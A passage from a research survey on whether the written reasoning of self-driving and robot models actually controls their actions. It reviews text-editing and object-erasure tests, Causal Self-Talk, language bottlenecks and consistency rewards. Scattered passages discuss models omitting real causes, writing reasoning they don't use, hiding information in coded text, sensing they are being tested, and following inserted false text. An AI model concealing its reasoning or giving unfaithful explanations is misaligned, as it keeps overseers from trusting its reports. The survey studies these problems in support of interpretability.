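The models also differ in how easily their paths move. To put them on a common scale, the researchers blanked each model's camera images and measured how far its path moved, which was 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. Dividing the effect of each edit by that distance gives the following percentages. The AutoVLA figures are from PhysicalAI-AV.

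| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded most when the text was deleted or made meaningless, and much less when it stated a different decision. The negative figure for ORION means that reversing the decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 had nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting its text made almost no difference, but all three changes of decision moved the path. The largest effect of content in any model occurred when Alpamayo-1.5 received a rewritten decision, and was 19.46 per cent of the camera effect.

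Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, though the test probably understates how much the content of the reasoning affects their driving. For these two models, the researchers changed the decision only in the part of the text that stated or justified the manoeuvre, so the rest may still have supported the original decision. For the Alpamayo models, they edited the whole explanation, which is usually a single sentence.

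Whether "weak" is the right word for Alpamayo-1.5 depends on the comparison. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so a car should respond to it more than to a sentence. In distance, the same 19.46 per cent is a shift of 0.64 metres on average along the path and 2.09 metres at its end, beyond the shift that a paraphrase causes. This is a substantial change of position, since a traffic lane is typically three to four metres wide.

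How far a planned path moves when the reasoning text is changed does not show whether it moved in the way the new text called for, as it must if the plan depends on the text. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence of this. When they inserted text about a pedestrian or a car into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning on an empty simulated road, the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 and 0.39 metres respectively. Text that called for speeding up raised it by 0.08 metres. When the model drove with the text about a car inserted at every step, it had covered 20.1 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

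On another simulated route, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials, and its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time, so the reasoning was controlling the car even though it was false. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects would probably be smaller on real roads. The model had trained on real driving, so it may have interpreted the simulated images less well and relied more on the text.

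They also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in version 1.5, and they attribute the difference to the later version's reinforcement learning. But version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Erasing the object a model names

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the stated cause was real by removing the object from the images, because editing the reasoning does not show this. In every camera view, they located the object that the model's reasoning named as relevant. They then used an image-editing model to fill in the background and remove shadows and reflections that might have given the object away. Human raters scored the results 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, then had the driving model write new reasoning and plan a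 new path.

AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models stopped mentioning the object once it was removed, which is good evidence that their references to objects come from the images rather than from stock phrases. But the new path did not always match the new decision. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation was that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed almost the same. That path can hardly be a nudge in both directions, so at least one explanation described it wrongly.

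Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their test also changes both the image and the reasoning text, because the model rewrites its reasoning after the object disappears. If the path changes too, either or both could be the cause. Separating them would require another run with the edited image and the original text.

### Agreement without dependence, and the reverse

Manalu and colleagues also measured agreement directly. They took the unedited scenes in which a model's stated move was to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

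| Model | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, on PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, on PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, on PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated decision, but editing that decision hardly changed the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed more when its text was edited, but it ended on the stated side no more often than expected by chance. Which model's explanations seem better therefore depends on whether a researcher measures agreement or the effect of edits.

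Forward motion shows the same reversal with a different pair of models. ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed better than Alpamayo-1.5's did, but only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the text's meaning. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's disagreement came from timing, because it tended to brake early, slow to a crawl well before the obstacle and keep writing that it should slow down.

If the words and the path have a common cause, we would expect them to agree even when the path doesn't depend on the words. AutoVLA receives a navigation instruction, so an instruction to turn left could lead it to write "left" and to steer left without either affecting the other. The distances on DriveLM fit this explanation. AutoVLA's typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of these scenes were turns at junctions. The path can also depend on the words but agree poorly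 with them, because the text is only one influence on the path. The text can shift the path towards the stated manoeuvre, but not far enough to carry it out.

### Left and right on a curving road

The poor agreement of the Alpamayo models may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's initial heading. That works for a turn at a junction, but a nudge moves the car only a metre or so within its lane, and a bend in the road may shift the endpoint much further.

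A car that travels a distance d round a gentle bend of radius r ends up about d²/(2r) to the side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, it covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path. If the bend has a radius of 300 metres, the path ends 6.8 metres to one side, even if the car stays in the centre of its lane. A nudge of 1.5 metres the other way would still leave the endpoint on the same side.

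Yu and colleagues describe a real case of this. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a bin was encroaching on its lane. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading, but the lane also bent to the right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, a nudge of 1.5 metres in the stated direction. A check of the endpoint alone would count the path as contradicting the explanation.

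Measuring a car's sideways offset from its lane requires a detailed map, because the researcher first has to work out which lane the car is following. Yu and colleagues calculated the path's offset from each possible route at every moment and chose the route with the smallest sum of squared offsets. They then had language models judge whether each explanation fitted its path. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only the raw positions, it wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 consistent pairs and found 18 of the 26 real mismatches. When it also had the offsets from the lane, it wrongly flagged 4 and found 21.

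Human annotators judged that 74 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's paths in this set carried out the stated manoeuvre, compared with 46 per cent in the left-or-right test. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues included easier manoeuvres, such as keeping to a lane, and excluded explanations that misdescribed the scene. A single annotator labelled most of the pairs, though a second agreed on all ten that both checked. Even so, the endpoint test probably exaggerates how often the model's paths contradict its explanations.

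At least some of the measured disagreement is probably real. If bends to the left and right were equally common, they would roughly cancel out, and nudges of about a metre each way should leave the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" a metre or two apart. For Alpamayo-1.5, they were 0.01 metres apart. However, bends of several metres make that comparison noisy, and a car that nudges round an obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Repeating the test with the car's offset from the lane, measured as it passes the obstacle, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

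### What the tests cannot show

A researcher who edits an agent's reasoning may give it input unlike anything in its training data. Few driving models are trained on rows of dots, so a large response to such filler may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than a dependence on meaningful text. The controls deal with only part of this problem. When Nguyen and colleagues reinserted each model's own text, the path did not change in any of 24 experiments, so the method of inserting text was not distorting the results. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase allows for new wording. But neither control accounts for text that doesn't fit the scene, such as a warning about a pedestrian on an empty road. ORION's response to "depicts" illustrates the danger, because a researcher who had tested only sensible sentences might have concluded that their meaning controlled the car.

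A small response is also ambiguous, because a well-trained model might reasonably rely on the images when the inserted text contradicts them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a strong visual signal can mask the influence of the text. If so, the text might matter most in scenes where the images don't settle the decision, and an average over all scenes would hide this.

An agent's action may also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a car stops if its images show a pedestrian or if its text mentions one. When both are present, the car still stops if only the pedestrian is erased from the images or only the mention is removed from the text. Testing each change separately would suggest that neither input matters, although making both changes would cause the car to drive on.

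The same difficulty affects the definition of a cause. *CausalDriveBench* labels an object in a driving scene "active" if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. When the car is waiting at a red light behind a stopped car, neither the light nor the stopped car is active by this rule, because removing one leaves the other to keep the car waiting. Testing every combination solves the problem in principle, but the number of versions of the scene doubles with each factor that can be present or absent, so ten factors need 1,024 versions.

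Omissions are the hardest mismatch to find, because a researcher has to guess what the agent left out. Manalu and colleagues erased only objects the model had named, so their test could show that a named cause was irrelevant but could not find a cause the model never mentioned. To find omissions, a researcher has to change things the explanation does not mention, such as the car's recent motion or the brake lights ahead, and even a long search covers only the factors the researcher thinks to try.

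An explanation can omit a cause without being deceitful. It may have been too short to include a minor cause, or the model may have learned from its examples to give the usual reason for a manoeuvre. In the Alpamayo models, a separate decoder produces the path, so something in its computation could affect the driving without reaching the part that writes the explanation. To establish deceit, researchers would need evidence that the model had represented the real cause when it wrote the explanation, and that something in its training or instructions had led it to conceal that cause. Tests that change the text or the scene and observe the action provide neither kind of evidence.

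## Making the action depend on the explanation

An explanation that an agent computes from its memory contains nothing that the memory lacks, so a policy that receives both can do equally well without the explanation. Researchers have three main ways to make the action depend on the explanation. They can erase part of the agent's memory so that it needs the explanation, train the agent on scenes where only the words determine the right action, or limit the policy to readable input.

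### Why a policy can ignore its own words

Information theory gives this redundancy an exact form. Let m be the agent's memory, z the explanation it computes from m, and a* the best action given the true state of the world. If H is uncertainty in bits, the information that z adds about the best action is:

I(a*; z | m) = H(a* | m) − H(a* | m, z) = 0

The result is zero because z depends only on m and, if the model samples its words, on chance.

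An agent that acts on a sampled statement can do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the agent's memory implies a 70 per cent chance that an object is in the red room and a 10 per cent chance for each of three other rooms, and the agent names a room by sampling from these probabilities. It would find the object 70 per cent of the time by always going to the red room, but only 52 per cent of the time by going to the room it has just named (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Training on reward would therefore teach the agent to disregard its own statement.

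The argument covers information but not computation, and a policy may have everything it needs in memory yet be unable to work out the answer in one step. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can do without the content of its reasoning. Small transformers learned to combine long sequences of elements from a finite group, a task that requires many sequential steps. They were always right when they had their reasoning text, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. So when the text contains working that the model needs, the model uses it without any special training, but braking for a visible pedestrian probably requires no such working.

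Roy and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to feed the explanation back to the agent. They began with a decoder that turned the agent's memory into a readable message, then supplied that message as an input at the next step. If x is the new observation and f is the network that updates the memory, the update is:

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

The message could now affect behaviour, but when the researchers changed it, the agent followed the new message only slightly more often than chance.

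Some current driving models behave similarly. *CausalDriveBench* inserted contradictory reasoning into two of them, calling for an emergency stop, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. Both models planned almost identical paths whenever they had either the camera images or the car's past motion. The text had a slight effect in OpenREAD once the images were removed, but no measurable effect in Alpamayo-1.5. The Alpamayo-1.5 result conflicts with the shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured in the same model, although they also found that the text had much less influence than the camera images.

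### Resetting the memory

Roy and colleagues' solution, Causal Self-Talk, makes the message informative by removing the memory that duplicates it. At a chosen moment, training replaces the agent's current memory with one from earlier in the same episode but keeps the current message. The agent is then like a person with amnesia who has left themselves a note. If t′ is the earlier time, the new memory is:

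m′(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t′))

The message now has to contain whatever the agent learned between t′ and t. The researchers tried three ways of training the agent to use the message.

In the reinforcement learning version, CST-RL, the agent really loses its memory during play, with a 3 per cent chance at each step, and has to earn reward using the message. The other two versions use recordings of earlier play, so the agent never has to act without its memory. Memory reconstruction, CST-MR, trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had, by minimising the squared distance between the two:

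L = ‖m′(t+1) − m(t+1)‖²

Policy distillation, CST-PD, only requires the agent to behave as it would have done. If π(t+k) is the agent's usual distribution over actions k steps later and π′(t+k) is its distribution after the reset, the loss is:

L = Σₖ γ(k) KL(π(t+k), π′(t+k))

KL is the same measure of difference that anchors use. The parameter γ sets how much each later step counts, and in the experiments every step counted equally, up to a randomly chosen end point.

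The test was a game called DaxDucks. The agent starts in the middle one of five rooms with differently coloured walls. The four outer rooms contain identical ducks, one in each. The ducks have the tags "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork", and the agent can learn a duck's tag only by entering its room and looking at it. An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" specifies the target. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one earns a reward. The agent then returns to the middle room for a new instruction. Before each trial there is a 10 per cent chance that the game shuffles the tags, so a good agent has to remember where each tag is and notice when the tags have moved.

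The agent's messages came in two forms. A "one-hot" message used a fixed code to name a room for each of the four tags. A language message was a single sentence about the tag in the instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." The agent learned to produce both from the true locations. A correct sentence gives two bits of information to an agent with no memory of the tags, because it picks one of four equally likely rooms, but none to an agent that already knows the location.

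Roy and colleagues measured agreement by checking, whenever the agent was in the middle room, how much probability its message gave to the room it visited next. They measured dependence by inserting a message that placed the target in a random room and recording how often the agent went there. The chance rate was one in four.

With one-hot messages, agreement was about as high under Causal Self-Talk as with the ordinary decoder and the decoder whose output fed back into the agent, so measuring agreement alone would have made all of these agents look about equally faithful. The methods differed in dependence. The ordinary decoder could not have any, because nothing connected its output to the agent's behaviour. Feeding the output back raised dependence by only a "relatively tiny" amount, while all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially.

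Language messages worked less well, perhaps because each sentence covered one tag instead of four. CST-RL still increased dependence greatly and CST-PD increased it moderately, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or had no useful effect. CST-MR requires reconstructing an entire memory from one sentence about one duck, which is much harder than choosing the right room.

The researchers also tested whether someone could guide an agent through its messages. They shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's own knowledge almost useless, and inserted a message with the correct location. The agents used this message to earn reward, most effectively after CST-RL. A person who knows something the agent doesn't could therefore correct its belief with a readable message and change what it does.

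These results are limited because all the experiments reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, and the researchers had to do the same whenever they inserted a message. They therefore measured how much the agent depends on the message when it has no memory of the episode to use instead. An agent with its memory intact might still rely on what it remembers over the message. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the reset is a restriction and suggest going back to intermediate memories, so that the agent learns to combine a partial message with what it still remembers, but they did not test this.

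Resetting to the start also requires the message to contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, which is realistic for four ducks but not for a city street. Another weakness of CST-RL is that it rewards useful messages rather than true ones. In DaxDucks, the most useful thing to communicate is a true location, so useful messages are also true. CST-PD is safer in this respect because it trains the message to reproduce the agent's existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good.

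DaxDucks also suits the method because the agent cannot see the ducks from the middle room, whereas a driver's main reasons for acting are usually in view. If a car's memory is reset while a pedestrian is in front of it, the next camera image shows the pedestrian again, so the sentence "pedestrian ahead" is still redundant. Memory resets should help most with things that are out of sight, such as a cyclist who has just passed behind a van.

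### Rebuilding a state from text

The natural language autoencoder is a more recent method that resembles CST-MR but applies to language models. One model describes a language model's internal state in English, and a second tries to rebuild that state from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write descriptions that make the rebuilt state more accurate.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, using English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers asked the model to identify each writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of four to eight of the model's internal states as it processed the essay. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions evidently contained information that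 is present in the model but missing from its answers when it is asked directly.

The descriptions can still be wrong as explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a state described as the model's belief that someone is testing it. The state might actually represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Either would be present in tests and absent elsewhere, so the description would identify the right state but misstate what it represents. The model also never receives these descriptions while choosing what to do, so its actions cannot depend on them.

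### The same scene with different words

Another way to make words informative is to change the training data. Robot recordings often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can infer the task from the picture. If ℓ is the instruction, v the image and a the action, then:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the image is known. When each scene has only one task, this uncertainty is zero, and the policy can imitate the recordings perfectly without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it by training a robot model without instructions. The experiment uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. The percentages below are success rates.

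| LIBERO group | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The Goal group is the only one with several tasks in the same scene, and the only one where removing the instruction seriously hurt performance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in trained models given blank or wrong instructions. The instruction mattered mainly when the scene left the goal open, even though a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal states more than 99 per cent of the time.

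In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the remedy to driving. They argued that a model can recognise a red light when answering a question and still accelerate. Writing instructions to match recorded drives would not help, because the model can already predict the recorded action from the image. So they created several possible futures for each moment, using a method they call Action Dreaming.

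The researchers saved the positions and speeds of the vehicles in a simulated drive, then computed what the car would do under a different instruction while the other traffic continued as recorded. The instructions covered speeding up, slowing down, reaching a particular speed, changing lanes and driving towards an object. Some were dangerous, such as steering into a traffic cone, which is a useful test because a sensible driver would do it only if told to. The car never carried out these plans. A switch in the prompt sets whether the model should follow unsafe instructions or reject them.

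The scoring rules compared the planned path with the instruction. A lane change, for example, succeeded if the path ended nearer to the computed lane change than to the ordinary drive. In a town that was not in the training data, the model followed 72.96 per cent of instructions. A version trained only on the simulator's standard navigation commands followed 56.45 per cent of instructions to speed up but 3.23 per cent of instructions to change lanes. Renz and colleagues report an average of 28.22 per cent for that version, and although the five categories they list average 24.52 per cent, the gain is large with either figure.

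The extra data did not worsen ordinary driving. The driving score was 85.07 with it and 84.41 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a score of 91.01 for a successor, LinkVLA.

*SimLingo* also writes a commentary before each plan. Unusually, Renz and colleagues could look up the true reason for each change of speed when preparing the training commentary, because the driver was a program that calculates its speed from a particular object ahead. But the Action Dreaming test uses instructions from outside, so it does not show whether the car would follow a changed commentary of its own. The driving score also hardly changed when the model drove without writing any commentary (84.41 against 85.07).

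A real robot has no simulator in which to replay the moment. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead had a vision-language model look at recordings and propose other things the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway. A simpler policy, trained on commands like "turn left", then produced the matching movement. If c is the simple command and o is the robot's view, the information that instructions add about actions is at least:

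H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The first term grows when the same view appears with several commands, and the second shrinks when each instruction implies just one command. The first term is zero if the robot always goes straight from a given spot, and 1.58 bits if left, right and straight are equally common there. In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three places, a model trained this way beat one trained on the original data by 27 per cent. Glossop and colleagues also describe this as doubling the success rate.

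### When the words are the agent's own

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, provide the missing test of an agent's own reasoning. They used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks to test DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes a new reasoning trace before each batch of ten movements. First they changed the object in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The model then reasoned about the wrong object and usually failed. Next they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the right one.

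When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all ten tasks. Success was still 38.0 points lower than in runs with the correct instruction, a much bigger shortfall than the predicted 5 to 15 points. The correct reasoning therefore recovered a little over half of the success lost to the wrong instruction, which still strongly influenced the robot's behaviour.

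This result also limits the redundancy argument, because a policy that could ignore its reasoning may still learn to use it. In ordinary runs the reasoning repeats a goal that the instruction already gives, so DeepThinkVLA could have learned to act on the instruction alone, but it learned to use both. Trinh and colleagues chose these tasks because language alone determines the goal, so the reasoning would probably have less influence on tasks where the scene makes the goal clear.

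In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), robots given new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes often repeated the movements they had practised there. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes almost the reverse problem, in which a policy links an instruction to a fixed movement and fails to adapt when the scene calls for a different one. Its remedy is to train on scenes that need different actions under the same instruction. A good dataset therefore has to include different instructions for each scene and different scenes for each instruction.

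Tests should also use pairs of instructions, because a car that always turns left will pass any test that only asks it to turn left. *Language2Drive* (2026) counts a success only if the car follows each of two alternative instructions when starting from the same situation. It found that neither good driving nor success on single instructions was enough to show that language reliably controls the car.

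### Limiting the policy to readable input

Engineers can remove the policy's alternatives to using the text, rather than give it an incentive to use the text. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Xing and colleagues, 2022) introduced HEX-RL, an agent that keeps its picture of the world in readable form. It plays text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player types commands and receives descriptions of places and objects.

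HEX-RL stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of short statements such as "egg is interactable". After each move, a language model answers questions like "What am I carrying?", and the answers update the graph. The graph's four parts cover object properties, the player's possessions, the objects in the room and the locations. The policy uses attention, which gives each item a weight and adds the items up in proportion to their weights. To explain a move, the agent takes the facts with the highest weights and puts them into sentence templates. In one case, it climbs a tree, takes a jewelled egg and gives the explanation "egg is interactable".

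Forty people compared these explanations with ones built from a simpler agent's attention to the game's text. They found that HEX-RL's explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, seemed more like human thinking and made the agent's choice easier to understand. These ratings measure plausibility, because the raters had no way to find out which facts had changed the agent's choice. An explanation such as "egg is interactable" would fit almost any action involving an egg.

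The restriction is also only partial. HEX-RL's policy receives the game's original text alongside the graph, so it can act on something that never appears in the graph. And a high attention weight need not mean that a fact influenced the action. If αᵢ is the weight on fact i and vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents it, attention passes on the sum:

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

If two facts have the same representation, weighting them 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same sum as weighting them 0.1 and 0.9. The policy therefore acts identically in both cases, but a different fact appears more important in the explanation.

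Language researchers had already argued over this problem. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Even when they could train a model to have misleading weights, those weights did badly in a simple diagnostic model, and they concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered when saliency methods exist for that purpose.

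Jain and Wallace's argument is the stronger one when attention is used to explain an agent's actions. Attention may be a good clue to what mattered, but HEX-RL presents its highest-weighted facts as the reasons for its moves, which requires a causal test. A researcher could delete the egg's entry from the graph and see whether the agent still takes the egg. Peng and colleagues evaluated the agent by its scores and by human ratings, which cannot show whether those facts caused its moves.

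### What a narrow channel costs

A strict version of the restriction removes every other source of information. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, do this for language models. The model writes its reasoning with the question in view, then the question disappears and it must answer from the reasoning alone. This is close to a memory reset that happens every time. If z is the new reasoning, z₀ is what the original model writes and p₀ is that model's probability, the reward is:

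log p(correct answer | z) − log p₀(correct answer | z₀)

They compared this with similar training in which the question stays in view. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Question in view | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
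| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Scores fell by 3.6 points on average, but almost all of the drop came from two tests, and on MMLU it was 13.2 points. Corrupting the reasoning reduced the probability of the correct answer more in these models than in models that could still use the question, so their answers depended more on the reasoning, as the researchers wanted.

A model could satisfy this requirement by working out the answer internally and writing it at the end of reasoning it didn't use. It could also hide information in a code. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model needs the written steps to solve hard problems, and that a penalty for departing from the original model's language discourages codes. They also found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could use the reasoning, which is good evidence against an elaborate code. It is weaker evidence that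 the original reasoning was used to reach the answer, since any model can copy an answer that is already in the text.

Acting from the explanation alone could reduce performance much more when the actions are physical. "Nudge left" does not specify how far or how sharply to steer, and a car steering from it alone could not stay in its lane. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) reports that an agent limited to text failed completely to solve mazes, while a conventional learner improved when guided by language. HEX-RL, which kept its second source of information, averaged 28.2 per cent completion over nine games, compared with 30.8 for the best rival and 22.6 for an agent without a graph.

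A sensible compromise is to base the decision on the text and the details on the images. Causal Self-Talk already works this way, because an agent that has lost its memory still sees the room it is walking through. All its agents earned about as much reward as the baselines. This is harder in driving because the images that show the lane also show the pedestrian, and engineers can't easily remove the pedestrian while keeping the lane.

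### Steering an agent without knowing its reasons

When an agent's actions depend on its text, people can correct the agent by editing that text. In an earlier robot experiment that Trinh and colleagues cite, rewriting the reasoning from human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. People can also check the agent while it runs, by changing a stated belief and seeing whether the behaviour follows. Roy and colleagues consider this especially valuable in unfamiliar situations, where past agreement between words and actions is a poor guide. But such an agent also tends to follow text that is wrong, as the DaxDucks agents did when an inserted message named a random room.

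Neither power reveals why the agent wrote what it did. A DaxDucks agent may go wherever its message places the gavagai, but "The gavagai is in the red room" doesn't show whether the agent saw the tag there or ruled out the other rooms. Chua and Evans found that language models often don't mention cues that swayed their answers. Hiding the question at the answering stage does not solve this, because the cue can influence the reasoning as the model writes it. A car could follow its sentence about a pedestrian completely, even though the brake lights ahead prompted that sentence.

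## Rewarding agreement between explanation and action

A driving model that earns reward only for its path gains nothing by describing that path correctly. Engineers can change this by scoring how well the explanation fits the action and adding the score to the reward. During training, the model produces several explanations for the same scene, each followed by an action. A formula or a critic scores each pair, and training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. If R is the task reward, C is the score for fit and λ is its weight, the total reward is:

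R(a, o) + λ C(o, z, a)

The added score affects the wording even when the action doesn't depend on the text. Suppose the car stops 70 per cent of the time in some scene, whatever the model writes, and C is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The added score then averages 0.7λ for "I will stop" and 0.3λ for "I will drive on", so training makes "I will stop" more common. The text becomes a better prediction of the action but still has no influence on it.

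Rewarding agreement can also make the action depend on the explanation. Suppose the car can pass an obstacle safely on either side, and the model writes "left" half the time and "right" half the time. Steering that ignores the text matches it only half the time, while steering that follows the text always matches, so training could teach the planner to follow the text. But the model would get the same reward if it always wrote "left" and always steered left, with no connection between the two. A high agreement score does not show which of these happened, so researchers have to edit the text after training and check whether the steering changes.

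### NVIDIA's rule-based check

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a simple version of this reward. One program converts the planned path into basic movements, such as gentle braking or steering left. Another extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning, and fixed rules compare the two. The score is 1 if both the speed and the steering match, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that contains no recognisable driving decision also scores 0.

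NVIDIA combined this consistency reward with two others. For the reasoning reward, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by how closely its decision and causes match the labelled ones. The other reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. Training also keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. The results below show the effect of adding the rewards in stages. A close encounter means coming too near another road user.

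| Rewards | Trajectory error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the text match the model's path less often. The grader compares the text with a label about a human driver, so the text can improve while the model's driving does not. Adding the consistency reward raised the match from 0.53 to 0.85 and also reduced the trajectory error. In one scene, the fine-tuned model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but it stopped partway and stayed there. After training with the consistency reward, it carried out the whole sequence.

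The consistency score appears to come from the same rules as the reward, so some of the rise may reflect gaps in the rules. For instance, rules that detect steering from the shape of the path could misclassify following a bend as a nudge. The training also works on action tokens, but in use the flow-matching decoder produces the path, so agreement learned with the tokens has to carry over to the decoder.

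### Which Alpamayo models had this training

These results come from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, whereas other researchers have tested 10-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA released the first of those in December 2025 as Alpamayo-R1 and soon renamed it Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA confirms in the model's FAQ that the released weights were not trained with reinforcement learning. Readers could easily think they were, because NVIDIA praised the effects of reinforcement learning in the post announcing the release.

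Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), and so was the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026. The model card for version 1.5, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the 37 per cent gain in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85. However, 0.85 cannot be taken as the consistency of version 1.5, because the card still contains a note to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model.

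Nguyen and colleagues were therefore right that only the later of their two Alpamayo models had this training. The models also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, which was 3 million reasoning traces for Alpamayo 1.5 and 700,000 for Alpamayo 1.

### The human evaluation behind Pinocchio

A path can match the stated manoeuvre even when the model's reason for it is made up. Foutter and colleagues therefore built Pinocchio, a critic that also checks the reasoning steps leading to the manoeuvre.

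The researchers were motivated by the 200-scene comparison of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The scenes came from NVIDIA's public validation data. For each one, an annotator looked at the camera image and both explanations, then judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Changed explanations were classed as better, worse, equally plausible or equally poor, and unchanged ones as correct or incorrect. Within each group, the researchers counted how often the path after reinforcement learning was closer to the human driver's, separately for forward and sideways error.

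Sideways error improved most reliably where the explanation had improved. But the later version also tended to do better where its explanation was worse, and where the two explanations were similar and neither fitted the scene. When the explanations were similar, forward error improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. The earlier version did better only where one poor explanation had replaced another.

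Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. That is fair, because they split 200 scenes into six groups, and some groups had few scenes. The annotator also compared the text with the image rather than with the path, so the study does not measure whether the explanation agrees with the action. If the earlier version was the public Alpamayo 1, the two versions differed in more than their reinforcement learning.

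### Five checks along a chain

The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained writes a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a pair of manoeuvre labels (z₃) before it produces a path (a). In their ideal policy, each stage depends only on the one before:

p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

They call a policy mechanistically faithful if the image can influence the path only through this chain, so that changing any stage changes everything after it to match. If a researcher replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", for example, the path must turn right.

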